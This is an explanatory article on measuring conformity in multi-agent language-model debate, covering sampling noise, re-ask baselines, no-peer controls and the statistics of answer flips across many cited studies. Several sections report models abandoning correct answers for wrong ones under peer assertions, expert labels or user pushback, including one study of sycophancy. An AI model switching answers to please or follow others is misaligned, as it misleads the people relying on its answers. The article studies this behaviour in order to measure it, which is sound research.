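# Separating peer influence from sampling noise in language-model agents

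## Why a changed answer does not show that a peer changed it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read a request and decide what to answer or do next. Developers often run several agents together and let each one read what the others wrote. In multi-agent debate, a common arrangement, the agents answer a question separately, exchange answers and arguments, and then answer again. Developers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes, but the agents may copy them instead. Many studies now measure how readily an agent gives up its own answer for a peer's, which researchers usually call conformity, a term from social psychology.

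A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions even when nobody has tried to persuade it. If an agent changes its answer after reading a peer's message, the message may have caused the change, or the agent might have changed its answer anyway. The two cases can look identical in the record of the conversation, which makes peer influence hard to measure.

### The two-round experiment

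The usual test has two rounds. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a typical version with five copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In the first round, each agent answers a multiple-choice question without seeing the others' answers. The questions come mainly from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style problems in subjects from law to physics. If the agents disagree, each one receives the question again with its earlier answer, its four peers' answers and an instruction to reconsider. In a fuller version, it also receives the peers' reasoning. The researchers then compare each agent's second answer with its first.

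Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, used a shorter exchange. Their agents hold a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether they feel positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. The prompt contains the agent's previous answer, the percentages of its peers who gave the same and the opposite answer, and an instruction to give a final "Yes" or "No" with no explanation.

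A flip is a second answer that differs from the agent's first answer to the same question, and the flip rate is the share of second answers that are flips. The peer condition is the version of the second round in which the agent reads other agents' answers or reasons. The flip rate in this condition does not by itself measure peer influence, because a model samples its answers and can give a different one when asked again, even without peers. If 40% of agents flip after reading their peers' answers, some of them might have flipped anyway.

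### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities (a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens). The model then computes the next probabilities from the text including the new token, so small differences can grow. For example, the model may arrive at option B if its second sentence sets up a physics problem one way, but at option C if the draw produces a different setup.

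An agent can give different answers to the same prompt, and its answer distribution is the probability of each possible answer. This differs from the model's confidence in the letter it finally writes. Hao and colleagues recorded the probability of that letter, which on MMLU-Pro averaged about 92% for correct answers and 87% for wrong ones. They note that this probability depends on the reasoning the model has already written. An agent can be nearly certain of B after one line of reasoning and nearly certain of C after another, and the answer distribution includes both.

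The chance that two runs disagree follows directly from the distribution. Suppose the agent can give *k* different answers, with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_k$, and suppose it answers the same prompt twice, with no memory of the first run during the second. The chance that both runs give answer 1 is $p_1 \times p_1$, the chance that both give answer 2 is $p_2 \times p_2$, and so on. Adding these up gives the chance that the two runs agree, and whatever remains is the chance that they differ:

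$$D = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

Suppose an agent answers A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. Two independent runs give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. They therefore differ with probability 0.54, even though the agent clearly favours A and no peer is present.

Working through each possible first answer gives the same number. The agent starts with A 60% of the time and then changes its answer with probability 0.4. It starts with B 30% of the time and changes with probability 0.7, and it starts with C 10% of the time and changes with probability 0.9. The products are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which sum to 0.54. The calculation also shows that an agent whose first answer was unlikely will probably change it even without peer influence.

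An agent that strongly favors one answer changes its answer less often when resampled, though perhaps still more often than one would guess. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and a single alternative the other 10%, two independent samples will differ with probability 0.18.

The formula assumes that the two runs are independent. This holds for a fresh resample, a new run of the original prompt in which the agent does not see its earlier answer. In the second round of the experiments above, the agent does see it, so the formula no longer gives the chance of a flip.

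### What would the agent have answered otherwise?

The claim that a peer changed an agent's answer means that the agent would have answered differently without the peer's message. Testing this claim requires comparing a second round with the message to a second round without it. The first round cannot replace the second round without the message, because the first answer was a single sample in response to a different prompt.

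The second round has a distribution of answers both with and without the peer's message, so the comparison is between two distributions. Suppose an agent answers A in the first round and then reads a peer's message in favour of B. It would answer B in 30 of 100 second rounds without the message and in 90 of 100 with it. The message clearly has an effect, but up to a third of the B answers given after reading it would have been B anyway, and the experimenter cannot tell which ones from any single transcript.

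An experimenter might have only one before-and-after pair, in which the agent answers A, receives the message, and then answers B. The second answer had a 30% chance of being B if the message had no effect, and a 90% chance if the message worked as described. B is three times as likely if the message worked, so it is some evidence of influence, but far from conclusive. The experimenter also needs the 30% figure to calculate that ratio, and it has to come from runs without the message. A single no-peer run is not enough to estimate it, because that run is only one more draw.

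The agent's explanation for its change of mind cannot settle the question either. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) note that the reasoning a model writes may not faithfully describe the computation behind its answer, and they argue that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed a decision. They stopped agents just after they had read the round's message, before any reasoning, and forced an answer. Among responses that ended in a changed answer, Qwen3.5-9B's forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases when the agent had read its peers, and in 22.3% of cases in matched runs without peers. The gap was narrower for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4% against 35.4%.

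This is good evidence that peers' messages affect these models, but it does not show which individual flips a peer caused and which would have happened anyway. On Qwen3.5-9B, about a third of the changes in debate were not yet in place at the moment of reading, while more than a fifth of the changes without peers were already in place then.

Comparing answers with and without a peer's message shows more about the peer's influence than either condition alone. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports such a comparison on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Agents endorsed a false answer 14.2% of the time with no peers, 32.6% after reading peers who were all wrong, and 9.0% after reading peers who were all correct. Because agents endorsed some false answers even without peers, only the increase of 18.4 percentage points can be attributed to the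 wrong peers, not the full 32.6%. The 9.0% rate is 5.2 points below the rate without peers, so it does not show that agents ignored the correct peers.

Without a condition in which agents reconsider alone, an experimenter can even mistake the direction of the peers' effect. Hao and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-Plus, a model from Alibaba. When its agents reconsidered MMLU-Pro questions alone, 74.07% of the second answers were flips, compared with 47.83% when they also saw their peers' answers. An experimenter who had run only the peer condition would have reported that peers overturned nearly half of the answers. In this setting, though, seeing peers' answers went with fewer changes, so an unchanged answer does not rule out peer influence. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the peers' answers steadied an otherwise very unstable model.

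### Asch's control group

Social psychologists faced the same problem with people, and the most famous conformity experiment included this kind of comparison. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) asked students to pick which of three lines matched a standard line in length. Each of his 123 subjects sat in a group whose other members were working with the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, those others all named the same wrong line aloud before the subject answered. Subjects gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time on these trials.

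Asch held that he could not evaluate this performance without knowing how comparable people judge when no majority opposes them. He therefore had 37 other students write down their judgements of the same lines without knowing their neighbours' estimates. Thirty-five made no errors on the 12 critical comparisons and the other two made three between them, giving the control group an error rate of 0.7%. Asch could then attribute almost every error in the main experiment to the majority.

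He could do so because people left alone hardly vary on the task he had chosen. If one treats his control group as a single agent that errs 0.7% of the time, the formula above gives a chance of about 1.4% that two independent judgments differ. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the line experiment and found an error rate of 33%. Opinions are less stable than judgments of line length. The same paper describes an earlier study, by Mallinson and Hatemi, of opinions on a local political issue, in which 38% of participants changed their opinion after a group discussion, but so did 8% of a control group that only read information contradicting their view. The study had just 58 participants, so neither figure is precise, but one still has to subtract the 8% from the 38% before attributing the rest to the discussion.

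Language-model agents' answers to hard questions are much less stable than people's judgments of line length in Asch's experiments. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o agents that reconsidered without any peer information changed their answers about 37% of the time.

### The draw, the request and the message

In a two-round experiment, an agent's second answer can differ from its first for three reasons. The model samples each reply from its probabilities, so the answer can change by chance. The request to answer again can also change it, because the request shows the agent its earlier answer and may hint that something was wrong with it. Finally, the peer's message can change the answer. Only this last effect is peer influence, but the flip rate in the peer condition combines all three.

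Hao and colleagues separated the effect of sampling from the effect of the request in a side experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They first put each question to GPT-4o three times in identical, separate calls. When they compared the answers to each question in pairs, 22.4% of the pairs differed. All three answers agreed on 136 questions, so the differences came entirely from the other 62.

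They then gave the model its earlier answer, without the reasoning behind it and without any peers, and asked the question again. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when given a neutral instruction to answer again, and 16.7% when told to "reconsider" the question. The prompts were otherwise the same, so a slight difference in the wording of one sentence nearly doubled the flip rate (a difference of 7.9 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 4.4 to 11.6).

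Asking again changed fewer answers than running the question afresh, most likely because the model tends to keep an earlier answer when it can see it. If so, the three sources are not additive in their effects, and an experimenter cannot measure peer influence by subtracting the 22.4% found in fresh runs from the flip rate in the peer condition. The subtraction would remove variation that the second round had already suppressed.

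Even without sampling noise, an agent may change its answer because it was asked to reconsider, not because of what a peer said. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, avoided sampling by calculating an agent's confidence in a claim directly from the model's token probabilities. Repeated readings of the same context agreed to within 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dhayalkar still included a control that asks the model to reconsider with no peer message, to separate the model's own drift from the peer's effect.

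Varying the strength of the message also helps separate peer influence from sampling noise. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert left the models' sampling settings at their defaults, so the sampling draw affected every answer they collected. But they also varied the share of peers who disagreed with the agent. Agents held steady at low shares, shifted sharply around a threshold and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash shifted only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini shifted when a minority did. If only the draw and the request affected the answers, the flip rate should have been about the same at every share, so the rise is hard to explain without the message. Still, the agent may have made some of the flips at any share without its peers.

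To fully isolate the effect of a peer's message, an experiment needs a no-peer condition in which the agent is still asked to reconsider and its answer is still sampled again. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, the prompts with and without peers contain the same question, the same earlier answer and the same instruction to reconsider, and differ only in the block containing the peers' answers. Batra and colleagues likewise remove the other agents' responses from each round's message, keep the number of rounds the same, and report every effect of debate as a difference from that condition.

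## Measuring how much an agent varies on its own

To measure how often an agent changes its answer without peers, an experimenter has to run it alone *k* times on each question. The experimenter keeps the prompt, model version and decoding settings (such as temperature) the same, makes each run a separate call, and counts how often each answer comes up. Ten runs might give A seven times and B three times. These ten answers are a sample from the agent's answer distribution on that question.

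### Keeping the runs identical

Holding the prompt constant means keeping its exact wording. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each GPQA-Diamond question to GPT-4o 100 times under several phrasings. Whether the prompt began "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question" made no clear difference to the model's overall performance, but on two of the questions the share of correct answers differed by more than 60 percentage points, in opposite directions. If the solo runs use one phrasing and the peer condition another, the baseline can be badly wrong for a given question even though the averages match.

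The model's name should include its release date, because a provider can change the model behind a general name. Meincke and colleagues used the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024.

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's answer. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, discard runs that ended because the account ran out of credit or the agent's sandbox, its isolated working environment, stopped responding. Suspiciously uniform results also need a check. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, used only models they could run on their own organisation's machines, partly because commercial services may have undisclosed caches, and stored replies would make an agent look steadier than it is. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a set of programming tasks, required a check whenever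 a model scored zero on all five trial runs of a task, since a broken grader would give the same result.

### From counts to a disagreement rate

The simplest summary of the counts is the modal share, the fraction of runs that gave the most frequent answer. It is 0.7 in the example above. With few runs, the modal share makes an agent look steadier than it is. An agent that splits evenly between two answers has a true modal share of 0.5, but the modal share measured from three runs is always at least two thirds and averages 0.75.

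The quantity *D* from the previous section, the chance that two independent runs differ, is closer to what a study of flips needs. Putting the observed shares into the formula for *D* gives an estimate that is too low on average, because squaring the shares includes comparisons of each run with itself, which always agree. With observed shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the formula gives 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42.

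The remedy is to compare only different runs. Ten runs form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. The seven A runs supply 7 × 6 = 42 agreeing pairs and the three B runs supply 3 × 2 = 6, so 48 pairs agree and 42 disagree. The estimate is 42/90, or 0.47. In general, if answer *i* came up $n_i$ times in *k* runs,

$$\hat{D} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{k(k-1)}$$

Any two different runs disagree with probability *D*, so the fraction of such pairs that disagree is an unbiased estimate of *D*, even with only two runs. With *k* runs, the naive figure is always (*k* − 1)/*k* times this estimate, which makes it a third too low with three runs and a tenth too low with ten, though the latter may be tolerable.

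*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compares survey answers from eight models using the probability that two runs select different options. It calculates this probability for two runs of the same model and for one run each of two different models. A difference between two models is weak evidence that they answer differently unless it is larger than the differences between runs of each model.

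The experimenter should record each answer, not just whether it was right. Much work on reliability uses a coarser measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, defines outcome consistency in terms of whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails at the same task. If the correct answer is A, an agent that answers B and then C has failed consistently, even though it changed its answer. Counts of right and wrong answers miss some of the variation, and they don't show how often the agent would have reached a particular peer's answer alone.

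### Fresh resamples and re-asks

The estimator applies to fresh resamples. To get a solo baseline from re-asks, the experimenter includes one earlier answer in the prompt, runs that prompt repeatedly, and calculates the share of runs whose answer differs from the earlier one. This baseline can differ a lot from the one based on fresh resamples.

Hao and colleagues measured both in the GPQA-Diamond side experiment from the previous section. The disagreement rate among the three fresh calls implies that about 53 of the 62 questions with differing answers split two to one and about nine produced three different answers.

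The 594 answers from these calls were then the starting points for both re-asks, the neutral one and the one with an instruction to reconsider.

| What GPT-4o received | Answers that differed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original question, in a fresh call | 22.4% | 17.8% to 27.1% |
| The question and its earlier answer, with "answer again" | 8.8% | 5.9% to 11.8% |
| The question and its earlier answer, with "reconsider" | 16.7% | 13.3% to 20.2% |

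The model changed about 52 of the 594 answers under the neutral instruction and about 99 when told to reconsider. Its answers were clearly steadier under the neutral instruction than across fresh calls. The evidence that they were also steadier under "reconsider" is weaker, because the interval for "reconsider" overlaps the one for fresh calls and Hao and colleagues do not report an interval for the difference.

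An experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, helps explain why seeing an earlier answer can make a model less likely to change it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave advice presented as coming from another model, or, in the neutral version, "xx" in place of the advice. It also either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". With neutral advice, the model changed its choice about 12% of the time when its first answer was hidden (calculated from the reported averages), and never in 2,000 questions when that answer was visible.

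Seeing its first answer seems to raise the model's confidence in it. On the latitude questions, the probability the model gave to its first choice rose by about 0.21 on average when that choice was visible. To test whether the model just copies what it sees, Kumaran and colleagues used an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes showed the model a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still processing the question.

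*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates the effect of a visible answer more tightly by placing a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own earlier turn and then asking a different question. The two prompts differ only in that token, yet the odds of the second answer shift. Within each model, most of the shift runs through a single direction in its internal activity. Removing that direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect. The effect depends on the model's size and training, so an earlier answer may not always steady a later one.

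In some settings, a model's answers vary more when it can see its past answers. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked models the same question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times within one conversation. For hard questions, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, GPT-4o's most common answer made up about 68% of its responses in separate conversations and 39% in the single conversation. For easy questions, the share hardly changed. Perhaps repeating a question makes the model more likely to treat its earlier answers as wrong. The result may not apply to a two-round experiment, where an agent sees only one earlier answer rather than up to 29.

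If the agents in the peer condition see their own earlier answers, the solo baseline should come from re-asks that also show those answers. Otherwise, fresh resamples are the closer match (the next section covers the rest of the second prompt). A study should also report which kind of baseline it used, because in the GPQA-Diamond figures the rate at which the model changes its answer alone ranges from 9% to 22% depending on the baseline.

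### How little a few identical answers establish

Suppose an agent answers A in the first round and ten fresh runs of the same prompt then all give A. It is tempting to conclude that the agent never varies on this question. Let *q* be the probability that a run gives any other answer. The chance of ten A's in a row is $(1-q)^{10}$, which is still about 5% when *q* is 0.26. An agent that gives another answer in roughly a quarter of its runs will therefore look perfectly steady in about one set of ten out of twenty. The one-sided 95% upper bound after *k* matching runs is

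$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Matching runs | Largest chance of another answer not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |

The first row matters for studies that call each agent once without peers and count it as stable if its answer does not change. Hao and colleagues define strict conformity this way and list the single call as a limitation of their study.

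These bounds are not best guesses. GPT-4o gave three matching answers on 136 of the GPQA-Diamond questions, and it probably wouldn't answer many of those differently next time, but we can't tell from three runs which questions are the exceptions. When Hao and colleagues ran five copies of the model on the same benchmark in their main experiment, the copies disagreed on 105 questions, compared with 62 in the three runs. Chance may account for part of the gap, since the two sets of calls were separate, but five calls also give more opportunities for disagreement than three.

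Running an agent many times reveals variation that a few runs would often miss. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 questions 100 times. The share of questions it passed was 17.7 percentage points lower when a pass required 100 correct answers instead of a majority, so the model was usually but not always right on about 35 questions.

An agent's average variation over many questions is much easier to estimate than its variation on one question. With three calls per question, Hao and colleagues could place the mean disagreement between 17.8% and 27.1%, because the errors on single questions partly cancel. Another study could use that average as a baseline if it had the same model, questions and prompt. The average does not show whether the agent is stable on any particular question.

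### One baseline for each question and each model

A benchmark score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of the individual answers change. Pinhanez and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the four-option questions in MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, ten times each at temperature 1.0. Its accuracy averaged 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, but the model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only half of the questions. Between runs, it gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

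Larger models often vary on only a minority of questions. Llama 3.3 70B met the same nine-in-ten standard on 94% of questions. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) reports five runs of 28 particle-physics software tasks on each of ten model setups, and 82.5% of the 280 setup-task combinations had the same pass or fail result in all five runs.

This is not a general rule, particularly for agents that use tools or take many steps. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions that agents can use a scientific simulator to answer. Over four runs, GPT-5.1 with a tool was always right on 42 questions, always wrong on 40, and inconsistent on the other 118. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%, so about 42% had mixed results. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent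 configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs.

Uneven variation is a particular problem in debate experiments because they select questions on which agents disagree. Imagine 100 questions, 90 on which an agent always gives the same answer and ten on which it splits evenly between two. Two fresh runs disagree half the time on the ten unsteady questions and never on the others, so the average disagreement is 5%. Suppose five copies of the agent answer every question, and only the questions on which they disagree go to a second round. Those questions all come from the unsteady ten. If the agents do not see their earlier answers and ignore their peers, half of their second answers will still differ from their first. An experimenter who subtracted the 5% average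 for all 100 questions would report 45 percentage points of peer influence where there was none.

Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in milder form. When GPT-4o was told to reconsider alone, it changed 16.7% of its answers across all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 39.2% on the 105 questions where its five copies had disagreed. The two figures come from separate runs, but most of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions. The solo baseline therefore has to be measured on the same questions as the peer condition, ideally with a separate rate for each question.

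The measure of how much an agent varies on its own also has to come from the same model. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had current models choose between a gamble with even odds of 20 game tokens or nothing and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. They then estimated the sure payment that each model valued as highly as the gamble. The standard deviation of that estimate was 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5, 0.034 for Grok 4.6, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They describe Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its larger standard deviation means it was less stable.

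Which model looks steadier can depend on whether the baseline comes from fresh calls or from asking a model to reconsider alone. On MMLU-Pro, five copies of Qwen3-Plus disagreed on 337 of 4,900 questions and five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048, so Qwen3-Plus was much steadier across fresh calls. But when Hao and colleagues told each model to reconsider alone the questions its own copies had disagreed on, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers and GPT-4o changed 37%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was steady on both measures, with disagreement on 141 questions and a re-ask flip rate of 11.9%. Each model reconsidered a different set of questions, and the few that Qwen3-Plus's copies disagreed on may have been unusually hard for it. Still, its first-round answers alone gave little reason to expect a solo flip rate of 74%.

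## What the no-peer condition must hold fixed

A prompt that shows an agent its peers' answers differs from the original prompt in several ways. In a typical example from *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), the second prompt has six lines such as "Mary: I go with (B)", and the agent's own earlier answer is still in the conversation. This prompt requests another answer, adds text, repeats an answer and names the people who supposedly gave it. Any of these differences could change the agent's answer, and an experimenter can separate their effects only by running second prompts that leave some of them out.

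### Seven versions of the second prompt

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) ran such a series on six small open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, on seven datasets, including MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions.

Each model answered a question and then received its answer back with one version of the second prompt. In the main versions that assert an answer, six lines all gave the same answer, whichever wrong option the model had rated most probable. Hu and Qu measured harmful revisions, which are changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, as a share of the initially correct answers.

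| Second prompt | What it adds | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain re-ask | A request to double-check and give a final answer | 10.3% |
| Length control | Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Invalid option | Six lines asserting an option the question does not have | 15.2% |
| No speaker | "The answer is X", six times | 66.5% |
| Labelled people | The same sentence from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
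| Conversational peers | Remarks such as "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is X" | 66.8% |
| Expert panel | The same sentence from six "expert professors" | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu took the option with the highest probability as each answer instead of sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same answer and sampling noise contributes nothing to the rates. Even the 10.3% rate for the plain re-ask comes from the change of prompt.

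### Asking again

The plain re-ask keeps the request for a second answer but removes the peers. Its wording should match the request in the peer condition, since "reconsider" can produce nearly twice as many flips as "answer again". Hu and Qu tell the model to double-check its answer in the re-ask, but only repeat the question in the prompts with inserted answers. The extra instruction probably makes their 10.3% baseline slightly too high. This matters little compared with a rate of 66.5%, but it could matter a lot in a study with a small peer effect.

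The request can also fit the task. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents make an assessment in an audit and then receive a follow-up message. In the control, the experimenters thank the agent and ask it to confirm or revise its assessment before the file closes. In the basic version of the other conditions, a colleague or executive disagrees with the assessment but gives no argument. An argument for a stricter assessment would contain different facts from an argument for a more lenient one, so the experimenters could not have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of information.

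Debates often run for several rounds, and each gives the agent another chance to reason about the question. Batra and colleagues kept these extra chances in their no-peer condition, which they call reflection. In every round after the first, each of three copies of a model sees the question and its own previous response, as in debate, but not the other two responses. The main runs had three rounds, and runs on a subset of 600 questions had twelve. Among groups that disagreed at the start, about 36% were unanimous by the twelfth round of reflection, through reconsidering alone, compared with about 94% to 99% in debate.

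After the first exchange, the two conditions also differ in the agent's own previous response, because a debating agent wrote its response after reading its peers. A difference in round three therefore measures the accumulated effect of all the exchanges so far, not the effect of any single message.

To study single messages, Batra and colleagues built four versions of each message from the first exchange: the full message, only the peers' answers, only their reasoning, and neither. They measured the odds that the model would choose a disagreeing peer's option over its own earlier one. Compared with the version without peers, the answers alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. Reasoning often reveals the answer, so the second figure probably includes some of the answer's effect. Still, a control that removed only the peers' final letters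 would leave much of their influence in place.

### Replaying one earlier answer

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied pushback from a user rather than a peer, but their method carries over. They saved a question with an answer the model had given and replayed this exchange many times, byte for byte. In one version, a line of disagreement from the user follows the answer. The control omits only that line and keeps the closing request to answer again. The effect of the line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

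In about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models, the effect depended heavily on the kind of pushback. On 240 short moral scenarios, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 percentage points over the control, while a hedged challenge that proposed no other answer raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the contrary opinion raised the rate by 13.1 points and the hedged challenge raised it by 21.7.

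Replays also show how much the results depend on the agent's own earlier text. Huang and Zhang replaced the saved answer with either a bare verdict or a verdict with a rationale. If the model gives this planted answer only occasionally, a fresh draw would usually return to the modal answer, the one the model gives most often when it works alone. Without pushback, models that saw a bare verdict left the planted answer 0.53 times as often as a fresh draw would, and models that also saw a rationale left it about 0.4 times as often. The flip rate under pushback hardly changed with the amount of text, so the measured effect of pushback grew almost entirely because models changed their answers less often in the no-pushback control.

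If an experimenter showed an agent its own full reasoning in one condition but only its chosen letter in the other, they would unknowingly attribute the effect of the agent's own text to its peers.

The no-peer condition must also keep the label on the earlier answer the same. Batra and colleagues swapped the text marked as the agent's own response with the text marked as a peer's, without changing the wording of either. Marking a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response within the prompt made almost no difference.

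### Filler and reasoning about another problem

Peers' messages make a prompt longer, and extra text may disturb an answer regardless of its content. In Hu and Qu's series, six neutral reminders nearly doubled the rate of harmful revision compared with simply asking the question again. But the reminders include "Please review the question carefully", so the increase may come from the repeated requests to reconsider rather than the added length.

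Batra and colleagues used blander filler when they traced how a peer's message affects the answer inside a model. They replaced the message with "Let me work through this carefully", repeated until it had the same number of tokens. Dhayalkar lengthened the peer's message instead. The shortest version has 7 words and the longest 21, but both contain the same numerical estimate, so the estimate cannot explain a difference in their effects.

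Neutral filler lacks the form of the arguments that agents read in a debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) therefore included an irrelevant-rationale condition, in which each agent received reasoning that its peers had written about unrelated problems. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds on questions from GSM-Hard, a set of maths word problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning. In isolated self-correction, each agent received a revision prompt with the same structure and its own previous answer, but nothing from peers.

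The table shows the average share of a team's agents that gave the team's most common answer after the last round.

| Model and questions | Debate | Irrelevant rationales | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 83.5% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 67.6% | 40.1% | 46.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 42.3% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 90.1% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
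| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 79.6% | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 83.5% | 81.2% | 84.1% |

Qwen and Llama agents agreed more in debate than in either control, and irrelevant rationales did not increase agreement. The extra agreement must therefore depend on what the peers wrote about the problem. But it was small for Qwen, whose agents already agreed 81.7% of the time on the multiple-choice questions when they worked alone. Ministral agents agreed no more in debate than alone, and on maths they agreed much less. More agreement did not bring more correct answers, since team accuracy was lower in debate than in self-correction in all six comparisons, though some of the gaps could be chance.

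Ministral's maths results show why the irrelevant rationales are worth including. Its teams got 48.3% of the problems right after self-correction, 31.3% after reading irrelevant rationales and 20.7% after debate. Accuracy was therefore 17 points lower than after self-correction even when the reasoning had nothing to do with the problem. If self-correction had been the only control, the peers' arguments would have seemed responsible for the whole 27.6-point loss after debate.

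Some of that loss may come from answers that the software cut short. Agents could write only 350 tokens per turn on the maths problems, and Ministral wrote longer answers when it read more. The same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's answers to the multiple-choice questions unusable before Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 tokens. Batra and colleagues chose a limit of 2,048 because a limit of 512 would have cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the final answer. Both conditions need the same limit, with enough room for the longer answers that peers' messages may lead to. Reporting how many answers were unusable in each condition would also help.

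Irrelevant reasoning is an imperfect control. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that agents may pick up useful arithmetic steps from it. It was also shorter than the peers' real messages. For Qwen on the maths problems, the prompts totalled about 11,100 tokens per problem, compared with 15,800 in debate. Irrelevant reasoning can also disrupt the agent's answer more than neutral text does. Batra and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B by inserting text just before they forced an answer. Neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection about as wide as before, while reasoning about another question cut it from 43.0 to 4.6 percentage points. Studies should include both kinds of text if resources allow.

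*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses a similar swap for agents that exchange internal model states instead of words. The researchers replace a message with one that has the same structure but was generated for another example. In a further test, the receiving agent generates the message itself with the same amount of computation. If its own message helps just as much, the agent gained nothing from having a peer.

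### An impossible answer and an answer without a speaker

None of these controls states an answer. Hu and Qu's invalid-option prompt does, but the model cannot choose that answer, such as E when the options run from A to D. The rate was 15.2%, lower than with neutral reminders, so repeating a sentence of this form does little by itself. A model can dismiss an impossible option more easily than a plausible one. But plausibility doesn't seem to matter much among real options, since the rate was still 60.7% when the lines asserted a randomly chosen wrong option with no speaker.

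The no-speaker prompt contains six lines that assert a real answer option, introduced only as text that appeared before the final answer, with no mention of a person or group. Given this prompt, models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, and 65.9% when each line was worded differently. Repetition does not seem necessary for the effect. In a smaller test with two of the models, a single line without a speaker changed 91.6% of correct answers, and six copies of it changed 74.7%.

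Naming a speaker made less difference than asserting an answer. Labels such as "Person 1" lowered the rate by 9.1 points on average, but the direction varied by model. The rate rose from 68.6% to 77.8% for Llama 3.1 and fell from 91.8% to 60.9% for the largest Qwen2.5 model. The expert panel raised the rate in all six models, by 12.9 points on average. Most of that increase seems to come from the sentence introducing a panel of professors, because putting the word "Expert" in front of each line added little when Hu and Qu tested it separately.

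When the six lines without a speaker asserted the correct answer, which the model had already given, the model still switched to a wrong answer 25.7% of the time. Some of the harmful revisions in the 66.5% figure may therefore have occurred because the inserted text disrupted the model's answer without persuading it. The harmful revision rate under wrong assertions is about 41 points higher than under correct assertions, compared with 56 points higher than under the plain re-ask.

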